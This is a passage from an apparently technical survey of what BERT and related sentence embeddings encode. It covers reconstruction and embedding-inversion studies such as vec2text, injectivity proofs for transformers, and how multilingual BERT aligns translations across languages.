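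An untrained encoder might also do quite well. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in a GPT-type transformer with random weights, two different texts get different vectors at the last token with probability one. The vectors are analytic functions of the weights (a strong form of smoothness), so two texts can share a vector either for all settings of the weights or for a vanishingly small set of them. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two texts different vectors. Training by gradient descent preserves the property. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a similar result for every layer of an untrained transformer.

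Neither theorem covers BERT's averaged vectors. Even when two sentences have different vectors, a GRU may be unable to reconstruct each sentence from its vector. But the theorems show that a sentence can be recoverable in principle from a network that was never trained, so recoverability alone is not evidence that an encoder has learned meaning. A fair test of BERT would use the same decoder on at least three other encoders: frozen BERT, frozen BERT with random weights, and averaged context-free word vectors.

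Without those comparisons, the BALM result shows only that BERT can be trained to encode a short caption as 768 numbers from which a decoder can recover most of the caption.

### Nine encoders and one kind of decoder

In *Vec2Sent*, Kerscher and Eger (2020) made a better-controlled comparison, though it did not include plain BERT. They trained only a decoder for each of nine existing sentence encoders, using 1.4 million news sentences of at most 15 tokens, and tested on 10,000 sentences from the following year's news. The decoder is a recurrent network with three layers of 1,024 units. At every step, it receives the sentence embedding and the previous word.

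They scored the generated sentences in five ways:

- the share that reproduce the original exactly
- the share that contain exactly the right words, in any order
- the first share divided by the second, which measures how often the order is right when the words are
- BLEU
- MoverScore, which uses BERT's token vectors to give credit for similar words

They also ranked the encoders by their average performance on 14 practical tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase and similarity.

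| Encoder | Numbers per vector | Right words, any order (%) | Exact sentence (%) | Rank, exact sentence | Rank, practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 1,024 | 3.45 | 3.27 | 7 | 1 |
| QuickThought | 4,800 | 22.27 | 20.02 | 2 | 2 |
| InferSent | 4,096 | 23.21 | 21.19 | 1 | 3 |
| LASER | 1,024 | 33.58 | 18.52 | 3 | 4 |
| Sent2Vec | 700 | 16.08 | 2.77 | 8 | 5 |
| Average, maximum and hierarchical, joined | 900 | 30.62 | 17.67 | 4 | 6 |
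| Averaged word vectors | 300 | 43.22 | 15.18 | 5 | 7 |
| Hierarchical pooling | 300 | 17.29 | 14.97 | 6 | 8 |
| GEM, a weighted average | 300 | 1.44 | 1.21 | 9 | 9 |

QuickThought, a relative of Skip-Thought, learns to pick out neighbouring sentences, and LASER learns by translating between many languages. Hierarchical pooling averages the vectors of each group of three neighbouring words, then takes the maximum of those averages in each coordinate.

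Averaged word vectors kept the words best but lost their order. A decoder working from these averages found all the right words for 43% of the sentences but put them in the right order for only about a third of those. One test sentence reads, roughly, "The point is," Stoller adds, "I'm not sure." The decoder wrote "i'm sure, it is the point" and attributed it to Stoller, dropping the "not" and reversing the meaning.

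The decoder reconstructed 15% of the sentences exactly. Since these averages contain no information about word order, the decoder must have supplied all of it from its training on news sentences. A perfect reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the vector recorded the word order. This is even more true of BALM's captions, which are more uniform than news.

Sentence-BERT ranked first on the practical tasks but seventh on exact reconstruction. For the sentence about Stoller, its decoder produced "well, i don't know, it's my question" and gave the speaker another name. The output is far from the original wording but closer in meaning than the sentence rebuilt from averaged word vectors. Kerscher and Eger suggest that an embedding may be more useful if it represents the meaning and logical structure of a text rather than its surface form.

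The paper suggests two possible reasons for Sentence-BERT's low score, that BERT's vectors depend on context and that the model was fine-tuned on entailment. Vector size doesn't explain the score, because LASER's vectors also have 1,024 numbers and its decoder reproduced 18.52% of the sentences, compared with 3.27% for Sentence-BERT. LASER is trained to produce vectors from which a decoder can translate the whole sentence, whereas entailment training rewards only information that helps to choose among three labels. The details that Sentence-BERT's decoder misses could have been lost in fine-tuning, or they could still be in the vector in a form that this decoder can't use. Testing plain BERT in the same way would have helped to decide between these explanations.

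Including Sentence-BERT also greatly weakens the evidence for the study's main conclusion, that reconstruction predicts practical performance. The rank correlation between the last two columns of the table is 0.48 for all nine encoders and 0.83 without Sentence-BERT. Kerscher and Eger correlated the scores with each task separately and report an average of 0.59 for exact reconstruction and 0.23 for the word-content probe. The low figure for word content conflicts with Conneau and colleagues' finding that it was the best predictor. Kerscher and Eger note that the choice of encoders may explain the difference, but nine encoders are too few to determine whether it does.

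The best predictor, with an average correlation of 0.69, was the share of reconstructions with the right words that matched the original sentence exactly. But three of the nine ratios don't match the numbers they were calculated from. LASER's, for example, is listed as 96.5%, although 18.52 divided by 33.58 is 55%. The 0.69 correlation is best ignored until someone recalculates it. The other rankings seem fairly stable. Replacing the decoder with a simpler network, or training on only 200,000 sentences, gave rankings that correlated at 0.80 or more with the originals on every measure.

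Kerscher and Eger also used their decoders on vectors that weren't made by encoding a sentence. They took the vector for "he visits italy", subtracted the one for "he eats pizza" and added the one for "she drinks wine". The decoder for LASER turned the result into "she visits italy", QuickThought's into "she visits france" and Sentence-BERT's into "she travels spain". The one for averaged word vectors produced "rate is". These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that Sentence-BERT's vectors encode a sentence's gist in a consistent way, even when the decoder can't recover the exact wording.

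### A learned alternative to averaging

*Sentence Bottleneck Autoencoders from Transformer Language Models* (Montero, Pappas and Smith, 2021) introduced AutoBot, which, unlike BALM, keeps the pretrained encoder frozen. It starts from RoBERTa-base and trains only a new pooling step and a single-layer decoder. AutoBot is trained on the same combination of books and Wikipedia as BERT. RoBERTa receives each sentence with some words masked, and the decoder has to write out the original from the pooled vector.

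The pooling step replaces the plain average with attention. It has 12 parts, each of which computes

z = Σₜ aₜ W hₜ

where hₜ is the vector of token t, W is a learned matrix and the weights aₜ are positive and add up to 1. The weights depend on how well each token's vector matches a query computed from the [CLS] vector. If every weight were 1/n and W left the vectors unchanged, this would be mean pooling. AutoBot can instead give more weight to informative tokens and choose which combinations of coordinates to keep.

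AutoBot's vectors reached a rank correlation of 58.49 on the STS Benchmark without any similarity labels, compared with 46.35 for averaged BERT vectors and 58.02 for averaged GloVe vectors. RoBERTa was frozen, so everything in AutoBot's vector came from token vectors that pretraining had already produced. Those token vectors may therefore contain information about meaning that a simple average loses.

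That reading goes beyond the evidence, because the comparison changes both the encoder and the pooling. Montero and colleagues don't report a score for plain averaged RoBERTa, so we can't tell how much of the 12-point gain comes from the new pooling step. The matrix W can also improve cosine similarity by rescaling the coordinates, without keeping more information than the average does. On the same benchmark, the normalizing flow gained 18 points, more than AutoBot did, using only BERT vectors that had already been averaged.

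Montero and colleagues made a fairer comparison by fine-tuning RoBERTa models on entailment data with different kinds of pooling. On the benchmark's development set, AutoBot's pooling scored 81.88, the mean 80.78, the [CLS] vector 79.67 and the maximum 78.76. Learned pooling is therefore only about one point better than the mean once the encoder can adapt.

Training on reconstruction seems to improve the pooling step. After the same fine-tuning on entailment, the test score was 74.38 when the pooling step had received only one reconstruction update and 78.59 when it had received 100,000, compared with 77.03 for the baseline. But when Montero and colleagues also let reconstruction change RoBERTa's last layer, the score fell to 77.24, and when they let it change the last two or three layers, it fell to about 76.2, below the baseline. BALM let reconstruction change all of BERT, so its vectors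 may have become easier to decode but worse for comparing sentences. Cheng and Callison-Burch didn't test them on similarity.

Montero and colleagues say AutoBot can reconstruct its pretraining data, but they report no accuracy or BLEU score for this. The nearest evidence comes from their experiment in changing the sentiment of Yelp reviews. They computed the difference between the average vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, added a multiple of it to a review's vector, and decoded the result. At the setting that worked best, a classifier judged 95.6% of the outputs to have the intended sentiment, so the decoder responds to sentiment in the vector as it should. But the outputs had a BLEU score of only 11.9 out of 100 against the original reviews, so much of the other wording changed too.

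Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measure more directly what averaging discards, namely how a text's token vectors are spread around their mean. Hara and colleagues scale each text's vectors so that the mean has length 1, and score a pair of texts by

(1 − d_μ) × d_Σ

Here d_μ is the distance between the two means, and d_Σ is the distance between the two covariance matrices, which describe the spread. Both distances are on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is high when the means are close but the spreads differ, a difference that averaging hides.

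They calculated it for all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 Wikipedia texts. The average was 0.396 for pretrained BERT, the highest of the encoders they list. It was 0.193 for a mean-pooled version of unsupervised SimCSE and 0.018 for GTE-base, another encoder fine-tuned from BERT. Fine-tuning usually lowered the score, but it raised one MiniLM-based encoder's score from 0.242 to 0.313.

GTE scores low because the spreads being compared are nearly the same, not because its averages preserve the spread better. With this scaling, d_μ equals (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine of the two means, so it is at most 0.5 unless the cosine is negative. A score as low as 0.018 therefore requires nearly equal spreads. Hara and colleagues find that in the fine-tuned encoders, the token vectors of a text lie close together. Each one already resembles the vector for the whole text, so averaging them loses little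 information.

Pretrained BERT's token vectors differ more from one another, so its average discards more. Some of that spread could reflect punctuation or position, so we can't tell from the score whether the discarded part matters for meaning. Hara and colleagues find that encoders with lower scores tend to do better on practical tasks, but those encoders also had more training for such tasks. Averaging also preserves information unevenly. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* breaks the token vectors of a newer sentence encoder into 64 recurring components and finds that a few of them dominate the pooled vector.

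## What recovering text from a frozen encoder shows

Cheng and Callison-Burch let BERT's weights change while their decoder learned, so their result can't show what the pretrained vectors contained. Privacy researchers have kept the encoder frozen and trained only the decoder, because companies often store embeddings on the assumption that nobody can turn them back into text. They have recovered about 60% of a sentence's words from mean-pooled BERT embeddings, but not the order of those words. The well-known cases of exact recovery involve other encoders. Even exact recovery is poor evidence that an encoder captures meaning, because an untrained network can also give every sentence its own vector.

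### Unordered words from plain BERT

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, tried to recover the set of words in a sentence from its embedding. For one of their encoders, they froze the original 12-layer BERT and used the mean of its token vectors as the embedding. They trained decoders on either 200,000 sentences from a collection of books or 800,000 from Wikipedia, and tried to recover the words of 100,000 other sentences from the books.

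The best decoder tested on BERT is a small recurrent network that predicts one word at a time from the embedding and the words it has already predicted. Of the words it predicted, 60.2% were in the sentence, and it recovered 59.3% of the sentence's words, for an F1 of 59.8. With Wikipedia as training data, F1 was 55.3. The same decoder scored 74.3 on ALBERT, a later relative of BERT.

Two other methods use BERT's own weights. The more direct one searches for words whose embedding matches the target, adjusting a weighted mixture of words at each position by gradient descent. It almost completely failed on BERT, with an F1 of 0.9. The other first learns a linear map M from BERT's embedding Φ(x) to the average of the context-free word vectors that BERT looks up at its input. It then looks for a few words whose vectors add up to that average, by minimising

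‖Vᵀz − M Φ(x)‖² + λ Σ z_w, with every z_w ≥ 0

Here V holds the word vectors, z_w is the amount of word w in the mixture, and the penalty λ pushes most amounts to zero. Words whose amounts remain clearly positive count as recovered. This method reached an F1 of 49.7.

The same BERT vectors gave scores of 0.9, 49.7 and 59.8, depending on the method, so a failed reconstruction is weak evidence about what a vector contains.

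The score of 59.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Most English sentences contain some very common words, and a decoder that always output those words would score well above zero. Song and Raghunathan do not report how much of the score comes from such words. Some of the test sentences may also have been in BERT's pretraining data, which included books and Wikipedia.

### Whole sentences from fine-tuned encoders

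Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, trained a decoder to reconstruct whole sentences, in order, from their embeddings. The decoder has GPT-2's architecture, with 345 million parameters, and starts from random weights. It takes the embedding in place of the first token and predicts the sentence one token at a time. All five encoders were frozen, but none was plain BERT. The closest was a SimCSE model that started from the larger BERT and was trained further on labelled entailment pairs.

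For this encoder, the reconstructed tokens had an F1 of 63.1 on chit-chat and 36.8 on Wikipedia text. The decoder reproduced 19.0% of the chit-chat sentences exactly, ignoring punctuation, but only 0.9% of the Wikipedia sentences, which are longer and contain many more names.

On other collections, the F1 for the same encoder ranged from 17.9 for sentiment-labelled sentences to 82.0 for dialogues with a fixed purpose. Li and colleagues found that the decoder for the sentiment sentences often just repeated common words, which they attribute to its small training set of 67,349 sentences. The scores therefore depend on the decoder and the kind of text as well as the encoder.

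Li and colleagues also ran a control that the BALM experiment lacked. They fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 on the chit-chat and had it complete sentences from their first token, without the embedding. On ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with the original, GPT-2 scored 13.2, or 22.9 when given the preceding conversation. The decoder with SimCSE's embedding scored 72.4. Guessing from the patterns of chit-chat explains only a small part of that score.

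In *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same five encoders and retrained the baselines, which are word-set decoders like those Song and Raghunathan used. The table gives the results for the BERT-based SimCSE.

| Decoder | Chit-chat F1, original | Chit-chat F1, repeated | Wikipedia F1, original | Wikipedia F1, repeated | Names recovered in the repeat, chit-chat / Wikipedia (%) |
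|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of words | 39.5 | 55.1 | 29.9 | 37.5 | 0.4 / 2.5 |
| Whole sentence | 63.1 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 36.4 | 51.0 / 15.2 |

Tragoudaras and colleagues reproduced the results for whole sentences, but the baseline did much better than before, and they could not determine why. On Wikipedia text, it beat the sentence decoder by one to three points for every encoder, even though it could output at most ten words per sentence.

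The last column shows that F1 can be misleading. The two decoders have similar scores on Wikipedia text, but the word-set decoder recovers almost no names, so most of its score must come from common words. The same may be true of the 59.8 for plain BERT, but that test used a different encoder and different sentences, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

### Guessing and correcting with vec2text

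The best-known result comes from Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. Their method, vec2text, checks its guesses by running them through the encoder:

1. A first network turns the target embedding e into a guess at the text.
2. The encoder embeds the guess, which gives a second vector ê.
3. A second network receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected text.
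4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to 50 times in the main experiment.

In the strongest version, the method keeps several candidate texts at each round and continues with those whose embeddings are closest to e.

One target text describes Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but described him as an artist born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. The second had the right year and profession but the wrong day and a town called "Egeland". The third had every fact right, and the fourth restored a missing comma.

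The encoder was GTR-base, which Google researchers built from the language model T5 and trained for search. It is not BERT, though its embeddings also have 768 numbers. Morris and colleagues trained vec2text on five million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens. Seputis, Li and colleagues repeated the test two years later in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025).

| Stage | BLEU, original | BLEU, repeated | Exact matches, original (%) | Exact matches, repeated (%) |
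|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 31.9 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 correction | 50.7 | 49.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 | 84.6 | 40.6 | 59.1 |
| 50 corrections, several candidates | 97.3 | 98.5 | 92.0 | 94.0 |

Seputis and colleagues repeated the experiment and confirmed the headline figure of 92%, but they used the networks that Morris and colleagues had released. Their result supports the original measurement without showing that retrained networks would do as well.

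Almost all exact matches depend on feedback from the encoder. In a separate comparison without the search over candidates, 50 rounds of correction with feedback recovered 52.0% of the texts, while a version that edited its guess without getting that guess's embedding recovered 4.2%. The starting text makes little difference. After 20 rounds, vec2text recovered 50.0% of the texts when it started from random tokens and 51.6% when it started from its own guess.

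Earlier decoders did very badly on these vectors. Morris and colleagues report a BLEU score of 0.3 for Song and Raghunathan's method and 1.0 for Li and colleagues', against 97.3 for vec2text. Before 2023, someone could have concluded from the low scores that a GTR embedding didn't contain the text.

Longer passages are much harder to recover. For an older OpenAI encoder, vec2text recovered 60.9% of passages about 32 tokens long and 8.0% of passages about 81 tokens long. Seputis and colleagues also found that it works best on texts of the length it was trained on. A version trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of the 32-token passages.

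### Newer encoders

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text for GTR-base and for two commercial encoders, from OpenAI and Mistral. They tested it on five kinds of text, using 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long. They allowed at most five corrections and did not search over several candidates. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces.

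| Kind of text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

The recovery rate for GTR-base falls from 92% to about 10% here, but the set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison. This version of vec2text made far fewer corrections and was trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, much longer than the test texts.

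The health-related instructions may be easier to reconstruct because many follow a template such as "What are the symptoms of...". Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they did not run a decoder without the embedding, so they can't tell how much of the reconstruction comes from the vector and how much from the decoder's own predictions. They report that reconstructions of ordinary prose score above 87 out of 100 on BERTScore, which compares token vectors from RoBERTa. They give no score for unrelated sentences, which could also be high because token vectors crowd together.

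Only the oldest of these studies uses plain BERT, and it recovers only an unordered set of words. In the experiments that reconstruct whole sentences, the closest encoder to plain BERT is SimCSE. None of these studies tried vec2text on mean-pooled BERT, where it might do better than the older decoders or might fail because the vectors are arranged differently.

### Room for a sentence in 768 numbers

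A BERT embedding has enough room for a short sentence, so a decoder that fails on one must fail for another reason. With BALM's vocabulary of 28,996 word pieces, a sequence of 20 takes about 296 bits, and an embedding has 24,576 bits. Even the signs of its 768 numbers would be enough, since they supply 768 bits.

The calculation shows only that a suitable code exists. BERT was not pretrained to find one, and a code can be too complex for any practical decoder.

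Experiments that add noise to embeddings or round them suggest that recovering a text's exact wording depends on small differences in the embedding's numbers. Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate of GTR's embeddings. Search quality fell by only about 2%, but vec2text's BLEU fell to 13% of its original value. When Seputis and colleagues rounded embeddings to 8 bits per number, search quality on one collection of arguments stayed at 0.281, while BLEU dropped from 59.1 to 19.0.

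At 8 bits each, 768 numbers still hold 6,144 bits, which is more than enough to encode the text. Networks trained on rounded vectors might have recovered more of it. But the experiments show that an embedding can lose much of the information vec2text uses and remain just as useful for search. Successful reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that distances between embeddings reflect differences in meaning.

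### Why an untrained network can keep sentences apart

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a transformer can preserve its input before training. Their theorem covers decoder-only models such as GPT-2, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. In these models, two different texts almost surely get different last-token vectors. Because the vectors are analytic functions of the weights, proving this for a pair of texts only requires finding one choice of weights that gives them different vectors.

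It is easy to find weights that give two different texts different final vectors. If the texts differ in length or in their last token, one can switch off everything except the input vectors, so that the final vector is the last token's word vector plus its position vector. If they differ only earlier, one can set an attention head to copy information about the first differing token to the last position. Because there are finitely many texts up to a given length, the result holds for all pairs of them at once.

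Training preserves the property because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about five billion pairs of texts in trained models and found no pair in which both texts had the same vector.

Even if different texts always produce different vectors, recovering a text from its vector may still be impractical. The algorithm in the same paper recovered all 100 of its 20-token test texts, including some random token sequences, but it used GPT-2's vectors at every position. It works through the text one token at a time, trying candidates until one produces the right vector. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work.

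The theorem doesn't directly cover BERT's pooled vectors, because BERT's token vectors also depend on later words and its usual embedding averages them over all positions. Two sentences could have different token vectors at every position and still have the same average. Li and colleagues describe pooled encoders as inherently many-to-one. That is true if the token vectors can take any values, but BERT produces only certain combinations of them, and two sentences would share an embedding only if their averages matched in all 768 dimensions.

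A similar proof for an untrained BERT looks possible. The average is also an analytic function of the weights, so for each pair of sentences the proof would need only one choice of weights that makes the averages differ. BERT rescales each token's sum of word and position vectors separately, and after that step the averages for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" will generally differ. Without the rescaling they would be equal, because both sentences contain the same words and the same positions. Such a proof would still allow differences too small for a decoder to use.

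Even with random word vectors, it should be possible to recover a sentence's words, though not their order, from the average of their vectors. A rule of thumb from sparse recovery is that about 2k ln(n/k) random coordinates are enough to identify k words out of n. For 20 words out of 28,996, that is about 290 coordinates, and BERT's vectors have 768. Song and Raghunathan's method, which finds a few vectors that add up to an average, should therefore work well even on vectors with no information about meaning. Consistent with this, a probe could nearly always identify a word from the output of Wieting and Kiela's random encoder.

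Embeddings from a trained encoder can preserve a text's spelling. Seputis and colleagues embedded leaked passwords with the older OpenAI encoder and tried to recover them with vec2text. It recovered 36% of the easy ones, such as "sandy13", and 4% of the hard ones, some of which are strings of random characters. With GTR embeddings, it recovered none. A random string has no meaning to capture, so vec2text can recover one only if the embedding has preserved its spelling.

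Vec2text needs more than a distinct vector for each sentence. Its corrections work only if better guesses tend to have embeddings closer to the target's, so they would fail with an encoder that assigned every sentence an unrelated random vector. Vec2text's success therefore shows that the space has some order, but a space arranged by shared words rather than meaning would have that kind of order too.

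### What a decoder can supply

An exact reconstruction doesn't even require an encoder. Subramani and Suresh (2020), in *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models*, kept GPT-2 frozen and searched for a vector z that would make it write a chosen sentence. They started from random numbers and used gradient descent to increase

Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

The vector has 768 numbers and is added to GPT-2's internal vectors at the input, at every layer and just before the output. On 64 sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia, GPT-2 reproduced 99.0% of the tokens on average. With the best of four random starts, it reproduced every sentence perfectly.

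The search found values of z that make GPT-2 produce the right words; no network had encoded the sentence into z. Different starting points led to different vectors for the same sentence. Whether a vector "contains" a sentence therefore depends on the decoder and on where the vector enters it. BLEU was 98.9 when z entered at every point, 44.6 when it entered only at the input and 3.3 when it entered only before the output.

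Subramani and Suresh also tested sequences of random tokens. GPT-2 reproduced most of this text too, but with about five times the error it made on real sentences. So the vector can store text that makes no sense, although GPT-2's training on English makes real sentences easier to store. When the researchers moved gradually from one sentence's vector to another's, GPT-2 produced well-formed sentences for much of the way. A fluent reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the vector encodes grammar, because the decoder can supply the grammar itself.

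The choice of decoder also matters when a real encoder produces the vector. For one encoder based on T5, Li and colleagues recovered between 6.9% and 23.8% of the chit-chat sentences exactly, depending on the decoder. Pretraining the decoder didn't always help. With SimCSE's embeddings, a pretrained GPT-2 reached an F1 of 51.7, while one trained from random weights reached 63.1.

### Mistakes that keep the meaning

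One reply is that the mistakes are more informative than the successes. If an encoder organises sentences by meaning, the decoder's wrong words should be related to the right ones, whereas if it only stores the words, the errors could be any word. Li and colleagues' decoder produced text about a violin when given SimCSE's embedding of "I love playing the cello! It relaxes me!" With other encoders, a question about the population of Fresno became one about Tucson. Kerscher and Eger's decoder for Sentence-BERT made similar mistakes.

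There is also some systematic evidence for this. Li and colleagues embedded the originals and the reconstructions with a separate, larger encoder and measured the cosine similarity between them. On chit-chat, reconstructions from SimCSE embeddings averaged 0.913, compared with 0.632 for text that GPT-2 generated from the first token alone. If the 19% of reconstructions that match exactly have a cosine of about 1, the inexact ones average about 0.89.

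The reply is reasonable, but the decoder can also produce a sensible mistake on its own. After "I love playing the", and with some hint that the sentence is about relaxing, "violin" is a good guess whatever the vector encodes about cellos. A similar word can also come from the word vectors, since "cello" and "violin" are close together in GloVe too. In that case, the mistake would show that the encoder preserves similarity between words, but not that it captures the meaning of the sentence. The cosine scores have the weakness that the role-reversal tests exposed, since many encoders' vectors barely change when two people in a sentence swap roles.

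All these examples come from encoders trained further for sentence tasks, and that training often rewards giving similar sentences similar embeddings. For plain BERT, there is only Song and Raghunathan's untested conjecture that their direct search failed because it found synonyms or related words instead of the originals.

Sentences like "Lilly loves Imogen" would make a better test. With BERT frozen, researchers could count how often an inexact reconstruction is "Imogen is loved by Lilly" and how often it is "Imogen loves Lilly". They would also need to train the same kind of decoder on an untrained BERT and on averaged word vectors. If the decoder trained on frozen BERT produced the passive much more often than the other two, BERT's pooled vector would have to contain usable information about who loves whom.

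## Whether multilingual BERT places translations together

A sentence and its translation have the same meaning but often share hardly any words, so matching them tests for more than the word overlap that inflates similarity scores in English. Vectors from the middle layers of multilingual BERT (mBERT) usually identify the right translation among thousands of sentences in another language, at least for European languages. But mBERT's vectors also group by language, and the cosine similarities between vectors from different languages agree poorly with human similarity ratings.

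### One model for 104 languages

Devlin and colleagues released multilingual BERT (mBERT) alongside the English model. It has the same 12 layers and 768 numbers per token as BERT-base. According to *An Empirical Study of Factors Affecting Language-Independent Models* (2019), its pretraining text was Wikipedia in 104 languages, split into word pieces from one shared vocabulary of 110,000. Training drew less text, relative to size, from large Wikipedias such as the English one than from small ones.

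mBERT's input has no language marker, and the model was not trained on pairs of translated sentences. Nothing in its training directly rewards similar vectors for "The dog is asleep" and "Der Hund schläft". If the two vectors are close anyway, the common space is a by-product of training.

Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, suggest that word pieces found in every language, such as numbers and web addresses, pull the words around them into a shared region because each piece has one vector for all languages. The effect would then spread to other words. Later experiments count against this explanation. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) reports that overlap in word pieces contributed little in two-language versions of BERT, while the number of layers mattered a lot. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*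 (2019) concludes that sharing the model's weights across languages is enough.

### Close to what?

If multilingual BERT places languages in a shared space, it seems that a sentence's nearest neighbour in another language should be its translation. This prediction has a weak and a strong form. It would be too strict to also require that nobody can tell a sentence's language from its vector, though a shared space seems to imply this too.

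Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe weak and strong alignment in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*. Under weak alignment, an English sentence is closer to its German translation than to any other German sentence. Under strong alignment, it is also closer to that translation than to any other English sentence.

They prove that even strong alignment can coexist with vectors that reveal a sentence's language. Each vector in their construction joins two lists of numbers end to end, one for the meaning and one for the language. If both parts have length 1, the cosine of two sentences is the average of the cosines of their parts. Suppose the meaning parts of different sentences never have a cosine above 0.5.

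| Cosine between the two language parts | Sentence and its translation | Different sentences, different languages | Different sentences, same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | at most 0.35 | at most 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | at most 0.70 | at most 0.75 |

In the first row, a search among German sentences always finds the translation, but a search through a mixed collection may return an unrelated English sentence first. In the second row, the translation always comes first, even in the mixed collection. A classifier could identify the language perfectly in both cases. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra coordinates are enough for the language parts of 7,000 languages, so mBERT's 768 coordinates are more than enough. Search results depend on how far apart the languages lie compared with sentences of different meaning.

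### Shifting one language onto another

Pires and colleagues tested whether mBERT's languages differ by a constant shift. They took 5,000 pairs of translated sentences from a machine-translation competition, ran each sentence through mBERT separately, and averaged its token vectors in every layer, leaving out [CLS] and the separator. For English and German, the shift is the average difference over the M pairs:

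s = (1/M) Σᵢ (vᵢ(German) − vᵢ(English))

They added s to each English vector and checked whether the closest German vector, by straight-line distance, belonged to the translation. This was true more than half the time in all but the lowest layers, whereas guessing would succeed once in 5,000 tries. The results were similar for English and Russian and for Hindi and Urdu.

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so s could be calculated without knowing which German sentence translates which English one. The experiment simply shifted every sentence vector in one language by s, without fitting individual pairs, and most sentences still landed near their translations. A shift alone would not have worked if the German vectors had been a rotated copy of the English ones.

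The shift moves every English sentence by the same amount, but it can still change which German sentences the search returns. Without it, the German sentences whose embeddings lie nearest the English ones are fairly close to all English sentences, so the search can return them too often.

Accuracy fell again in the last few layers. Pires and colleagues think those layers need more information about the input's language, because the model has to predict a missing word in that language.

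### Reading the language and subtracting it

Libovický, Rosa and Fraser turn the same idea into a general method in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) and an expanded version, *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020). They assume that an mBERT sentence vector is the sum of a part that is similar for all sentences of a language and a part that carries the meaning. Their method, which they call centring, estimates the first part by averaging the vectors of many sentences in the language, then subtracts it, which should leave the second.

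A sentence's language is easy to identify from the original vectors. In the 2020 version, a linear classifier given mean-pooled vectors identified the correct language out of 73 with 96.0% accuracy. FastText's language-identification program, retrained on the same data, reached 91.8%. Related languages also have similar mean vectors, and grouping these by cosine similarity mostly reproduces the language families.

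It is less clear how much of this information centring removes. In the 2019 version, the classifier's accuracy on mean-pooled vectors fell from 91.9% to 28.5%; in the 2020 version, it fell from 96.0% to 85.3%. Neither result is what perfect centring should give. If every language has a mean of exactly zero and equally many training sentences, a linear classifier can only guess, because the usual training loss is lowest when all its weights are zero. Accuracy on averaged context-free word vectors did fall to chance, from 99.5% to 2.3% across 44 languages. Perhaps the estimated means for mBERT were inexact. Either way, the mBERT accuracies are a poor guide to how language-neutral the centred vectors are.

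The results for finding translations are the same in both versions. Libovický and colleagues took 3,000 sentences that exist in six languages. For each sentence, they searched the 3,000 sentences in another language for the one whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to it. The table gives the percentage of searches that found the translation, averaged over all 30 ordered pairs of languages. XLM-R is a later multilingual encoder trained on much more text, also without translation pairs.

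| Sentence vector | Original | Language mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT, mean of tokens | 77.6 | 83.8 |
| mBERT, [CLS] | 63.9 | 68.4 |
| XLM-R, mean of tokens | 88.3 | 92.3 |
| Averaged context-free vectors, aligned with bilingual dictionaries | 11.3 | 49.6 |

Frozen mBERT therefore comes close to weak alignment on this test before any correction, and centring removes a little over a quarter of its errors. A linear map learned from translated sentences raises the score to 98.3. The eighth layer did best. The comparison with context-free vectors is striking because only those vectors had been explicitly aligned across languages.

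It is unclear which languages were tested. The paper's text lists Czech, English, French, German, Hindi and Russian, but the scores for individual pairs include Spanish instead of Hindi. If the second list is right, the averages cover only European languages, and mBERT may do worse on others.

Libovický and colleagues also point out that one could find translations by spotting keywords, since few other sentences in an assorted set of 3,000 will mention the same people and places. They therefore tried a harder task, predicting how much a human editor would have to change a machine translation from English to German. The source and translation are always about the same thing, so only small differences in meaning count. Even after centring, the cosine between mBERT's vectors for the two sentences was almost uncorrelated with the amount of editing needed (0.005).

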